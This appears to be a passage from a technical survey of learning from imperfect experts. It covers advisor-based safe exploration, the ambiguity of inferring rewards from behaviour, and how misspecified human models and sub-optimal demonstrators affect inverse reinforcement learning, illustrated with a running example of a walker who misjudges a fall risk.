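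The assumptions about the advisor are severe. A commenter objected that an advisor who sometimes errs will eventually fall into a trap, which makes regret linear. Kosoy replied that the advisor must become more careful as the horizon grows. In the example, the probability of entering the trap has to shrink faster than exp(−n^(2/3)), which for a million steps is exp(−10,000), and no human is that careful. The advisor must also avoid situations that would make its advice unreliable, such as someone tampering with the channel, as strongly as it would avoid the worst possible outcome. The post calls the assumption unrealistically strong.

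If the learner can see the reward, a much weaker advisor is enough, because the learner can use the reward to find out which actions are good and the advisor to find out which are safe. Kosoy calls an advisor sane if it never enters a trap and has at least a small fixed probability of choosing a nearly optimal action. With a sane advisor, the regret bound becomes O(n^(3/4)). Where there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random is sane, so the learner can end up performing far better than its advisor.

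*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes the reward entirely and studies a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Each round's payoff is the chance of getting through that round safely, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. In general, any algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, a learner that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes may be catastrophic, with its regret and rate of questions both tending to zero.

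Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding disaster to earning a high reward. Their learner may never see the same state twice, whereas Kosoy's 2019 analysis covers finitely many states. The paper assumes that what the mentor does in one state is a guide to similar states, but a less reliable guide the more the states differ. The learner asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen before. Its total regret against the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

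The drawback is that the guarantee improves slowly. If n numbers describe a state, the regret bound over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls like T^(−1/22), so making it ten times smaller takes 10²² times as many steps.

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be suboptimal, and their learner sees the mentor's actions but no rewards. It is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it may keep repeating the mentor's mistakes.

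## When the expert errs or the model of the expert is wrong

A learner that copies a flawed expert repeats the expert's mistakes, while one that infers the expert's objective may conclude that the expert wanted to make them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans well would have to conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help much, because the observer still can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

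One of their simulated agents is overconfident and takes a short path past a danger. Suppose, similarly, that a walker can take a short path past a drop or a detour that takes 2 minutes longer. The walker dislikes falling as much as a 100-minute delay and believes the chance of a fall is 1%, so the walker takes the short path. The real chance is 10%. An observer who assumes the walker knows the real chance will infer that the walker considers a fall no worse than a 20-minute delay.

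### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer without knowing how a person turns aims into actions. They call this step the planner, a function p that maps a reward R to a policy p(R). Their learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it would learn nothing from watching more. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

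In the two-state example, the expert moves in A and stays in B. At least four pairs produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What someone helping the expert would do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 in B, 0 in A | Get the expert to B |
| Minimises total reward | −1 in B, 0 in A | Keep the expert out of B |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Maximises immediate reward only | 1 for moving in A or staying in B, 0 otherwise | Help the expert repeat the same actions |

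Every reward is consistent with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching the expert in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R act the same way in all of them.

This ambiguity can lead to large losses. Whatever the learner does, its shortfalls under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals under R, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. In the two-state world, starting from A, the totals range from 0 to 1, so a learner that can't tell R from −R risks a shortfall of at least 0.5.

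### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They first show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the behaviour if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A program for the behaviour, in turn, becomes a program for an absurd pair if we add something like "ignore the reward and do this". If K is complexity and c is the length of the extra instructions,

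K(absurd pair) ≤ K(behaviour) + c ≤ K(any pair that fits) + 2c

This covers the last two rows of the table and a version of the last row with both signs reversed. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also takes only a few more symbols, so the reversed pair is nearly as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how biased each choice is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair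 contains a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't.

They present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of the argument. A reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. Perhaps the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour contains the person's goals and a flawed way of pursuing them. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the absurd pairs would be slightly more complex. Still, it would be surprising if the shortest program neatly separated the person's goals from their mistakes.

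The first step also has a gap, because a small difference in length may determine which of two pairs is more probable. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But lengths depend on the programming language, and a different language could easily change them by ten bits. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language be reasonable, meaning that its basic operations are short.

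The reversed pair seems the hardest problem to avoid. A program that minimises costs and a program that minimises rewards can be identical line for line. They differ only in whether someone acting on the person's behalf should make the number smaller or larger, and the program doesn't contain that information.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The learner can't get these from observation alone. People infer each other's wishes and often agree about them, so they presumably share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

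### What the replies assume

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few assumptions a learner needs. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This rules out planners invented separately for each task, but it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. Even one task with a known reward can settle the sign of the reward. If we know that someone wants a prize and we see them walk up to it, we can tell that they aren't minimising their reward.

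Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and predicted a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they first trained the network on those tasks, then kept it fixed and adjusted the rewards in the other tasks until its predictions matched the behaviour. When no rewards were known, they pushed the network towards optimal planning and fitted it together with the rewards.

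The test agents had various built-in biases and navigated small maps. Besides the overconfident agent, they included an underconfident agent, one that could see only nearby rewards, and two that discounted the future inconsistently. One of these last two set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. A learner that assumed this agent was optimal would conclude that the agent preferred the smaller reward.

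Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning biases from data and using what psychologists already know about them. A better network might change this result today, but the method would still need the same assumptions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone also has to make a normative assumption about what the person wanted in the tasks with known rewards.

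The learner can also take its model of human error from other research. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet when the time comes they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A constant discount factor can't explain both choices, but hyperbolic discounting can, because it gives extra weight to the near future. Skalse and Abate report that Evans and colleagues built this kind of discounting into IRL. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them.

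This approach assumes that the researcher has picked the right bias for the person being modelled. If a learner attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues point out that we wouldn't want the learner to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

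No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error can do. Skalse and Abate write f for the rule the learner assumes and g for the rule the expert follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. Skalse and Abate ask whether R̂ must be close to R. The table gives their answers for three assumed rules. Of the two exponential rules, only soft-optimal choice includes the bonus for unpredictability.

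| Rule the learner assumes | What the learner gets wrong | What the inferred reward is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential rule on ordinary action values | The amount of noise | Ranking all policies |
| Exponential rule on ordinary action values | The rule itself, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Finding the best policy |
| Soft-optimal choice | The amount of noise | Ranking all policies |
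| Either of these | Discount factor or transitions | No guarantee |
| Perfect choice | Anything | No guarantee |

Misjudging how noisy the expert is does no harm if the noise is the same in every state, because the error only changes the scale of the reward. A driver who takes more care near a cliff than in a car park breaks this condition. A learner that assumes the exponential rule on ordinary action values will still find the best policy for this driver, but may misjudge which of two flawed policies is better.

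The second row doesn't cover soft-optimal experts, even though the two exponential rules look similar. A soft-optimal expert may favour an action that leads to more choices later over the one that earns the most reward.

An error in the discount factor can be much worse. In the two-state example, a shaped reward with a large potential led to the wrong policy after a tiny change in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a learner has the same problem when it assumes a slightly wrong discount factor. However small the error, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least about 0.5, which on their scale is typical of two unrelated rewards.

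The proof uses rewards with very large terms that nearly cancel, and the learner may have good reason to exclude these. Suppose the learner in the two-state example knows that the reward depends only on the state. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5, it infers that acting in B is worth 0.56 more than acting in A, instead of 1 more, but it still ranks every policy correctly.

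With longer delays, the same kind of learner can make a sizeable error. An expert with a discount factor of 0.89 would be indifferent between a prize now and one 33 times as large in 30 steps. A learner that assumes 0.9 would infer that the later prize is only about 24 times as large. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward has to satisfy the restriction.

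Their example for transitions is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. One possible reward gives 1 for all three outcomes. A second gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal slip, which also averages 1. If the other directions follow the same pattern, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor the agent never slips, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

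The walker's mistake is also an error about transitions. The observer assumes the walker planned with a 10% chance of falling, but the walker actually planned with 1%. This error is large, and it does damage even when the rewards are ordinary.

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, even if the learner has the right rule. An expert who slightly prefers A acts almost the same as one who slightly prefers B, so a tiny error in the observed probabilities can make the learner infer the wrong preference. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't prevent this, because a reward can consist of a large constant and a tiny preference. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because such experts have little at stake compared with the noise in their choices.

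These negative results concern the worst case, where one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They don't show that inference usually fails, and Chan and colleagues' finding suggests that improving the model is worthwhile. But a learner can't rely on a nearly correct model to give a nearly correct reward unless there are also good reasons to restrict which rewards are possible.

### Experts with known limits on their errors

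A weaker assumption limits the size of an expert's errors without specifying how they arise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several sub-optimal ones. For each sub-optimal expert, the learner knows a limit ξ on how far that expert's return can fall below the optimal expert's from any starting state. A reward is feasible if it makes the first expert optimal and keeps all the others within their limits.

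The weaker experts provide evidence of how bad a mistake is, which a perfect expert can't. In the two-state example, the perfect expert's behaviour was consistent with a reward of −1,000 for staying in A. Suppose a second expert always stays in A, and the learner knows that its total reward is at most 1.2 below the perfect expert's. Let x be the reward for staying in A, and keep the other rewards at their true values. The second expert then earns 2x and the perfect expert earns 1, so 1 − 2x ≤ 1.2 and x is at least −0.1.

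A weaker expert helps only if it does something the optimal one doesn't and there is a tight limit on how far it falls short of optimal. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the feasible set takes more samples with several experts than with one. Their simple method of sampling every state and action equally is as efficient as possible when the weaker experts are nearly optimal.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not assume that any expert is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on its shortfall from optimal performance, and the learner keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. These conditions are linear, so in a small problem the learner can find such a reward by linear programming.

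Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards or leave it unchanged. The paper gives two conditions, either of which ensures that every remaining reward makes the truly best policy nearly optimal, provided the limits are valid for the true reward. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and has small limits. The second is that every seriously wrong reward is excluded by some demonstrator's limit, which can happen when each demonstrator is good at a different part of the task.

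The experiments were designed to have this property. In a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew the right way to use only one portal. The best policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, so that the twentieth was optimal, the shortfall fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

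The paper also tested a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made errors with the rest. The trained model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average with the new method and 32% with maximum entropy. A model that gave every answer the same rating would have scored 50%.

These results are good when demonstrators have different weaknesses, but a mistake they all share is harder to detect. If every walker underestimates the drop, nothing in the demonstrations shows that the detour is better. Assuming a tight limit on the walker's error makes this problem worse. The short path takes 8 minutes longer than the detour on average, because it saves 2 minutes but carries a 10% chance of losing 100 in a fall. If the learner assumes that the walker's choice loses at most 5 minutes on average,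 it rules out every value above 70 minutes for the time lost in a fall, including the true one.

It is also unclear where the limits would come from. Poiani and colleagues mention racing drivers, whom a team could compare by lap time, but by then the team has already decided most of what a driver should be trying to achieve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests that designers who don't know the limits should treat them as settings and tighten them gradually while checking performance, which requires another way to measure performance.

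A limit on a person's errors can rule out the possibility that they are minimising their reward, as long as the best and worst policies differ in reward by more than that limit. It can't rule out indifference, because nobody falls short when every policy is equally good. The paper therefore chooses the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. This adds another normative assumption, though one that is easy to accept in many tasks.

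### One mistake under four views

A learner that copies the walker's actions takes the short path and loses 8 minutes per trip on average. Asking the walker for advice doesn't help, because the advice is based on the same false belief.

An apprentice that matches the walker's totals for time and falls does no better. Syed and Schapire's apprentice could depart from the bad driver's behavior because other policies were better on every feature. Here the short path is the best choice for someone who cares only about time, so their guarantee doesn't require the apprentice to take another path.

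An online learner can imitate the walker with very little regret relative to the walker's choices. Its regret bound relative to the best choices also includes the walker's total shortfall, which grows by 8 minutes on every trip because the walker never discovers the mistake. An expert who was still learning would eventually stop adding to this shortfall.

A learner that recovers the objective using the wrong model of the walker also takes the short path, and it repeats the mistake in new places. Suppose another path has the same drop and no detour, but a railing would prevent all falls at a cost equivalent to 3 minutes per trip. The railing would save 10 minutes per trip on average, but the learner estimates that it would save at most 2, so it doesn't build the railing.

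With the right model of the walker's beliefs, the same approach can correct the mistake. A learner that knows the walker believed the chance of falling was 1% infers only that a fall costs less than 200 minutes, which isn't enough to choose between the paths. Suppose it then sees the walker take a 2-minute detour around another drop, where the walker believes the chance is 3%. The learner can now infer that a fall costs at least 67 minutes. On the original path, where the real risk is 10%, the detour saves at least 4.7 minutes per trip on average, so the learner takes it even though the walker never did.
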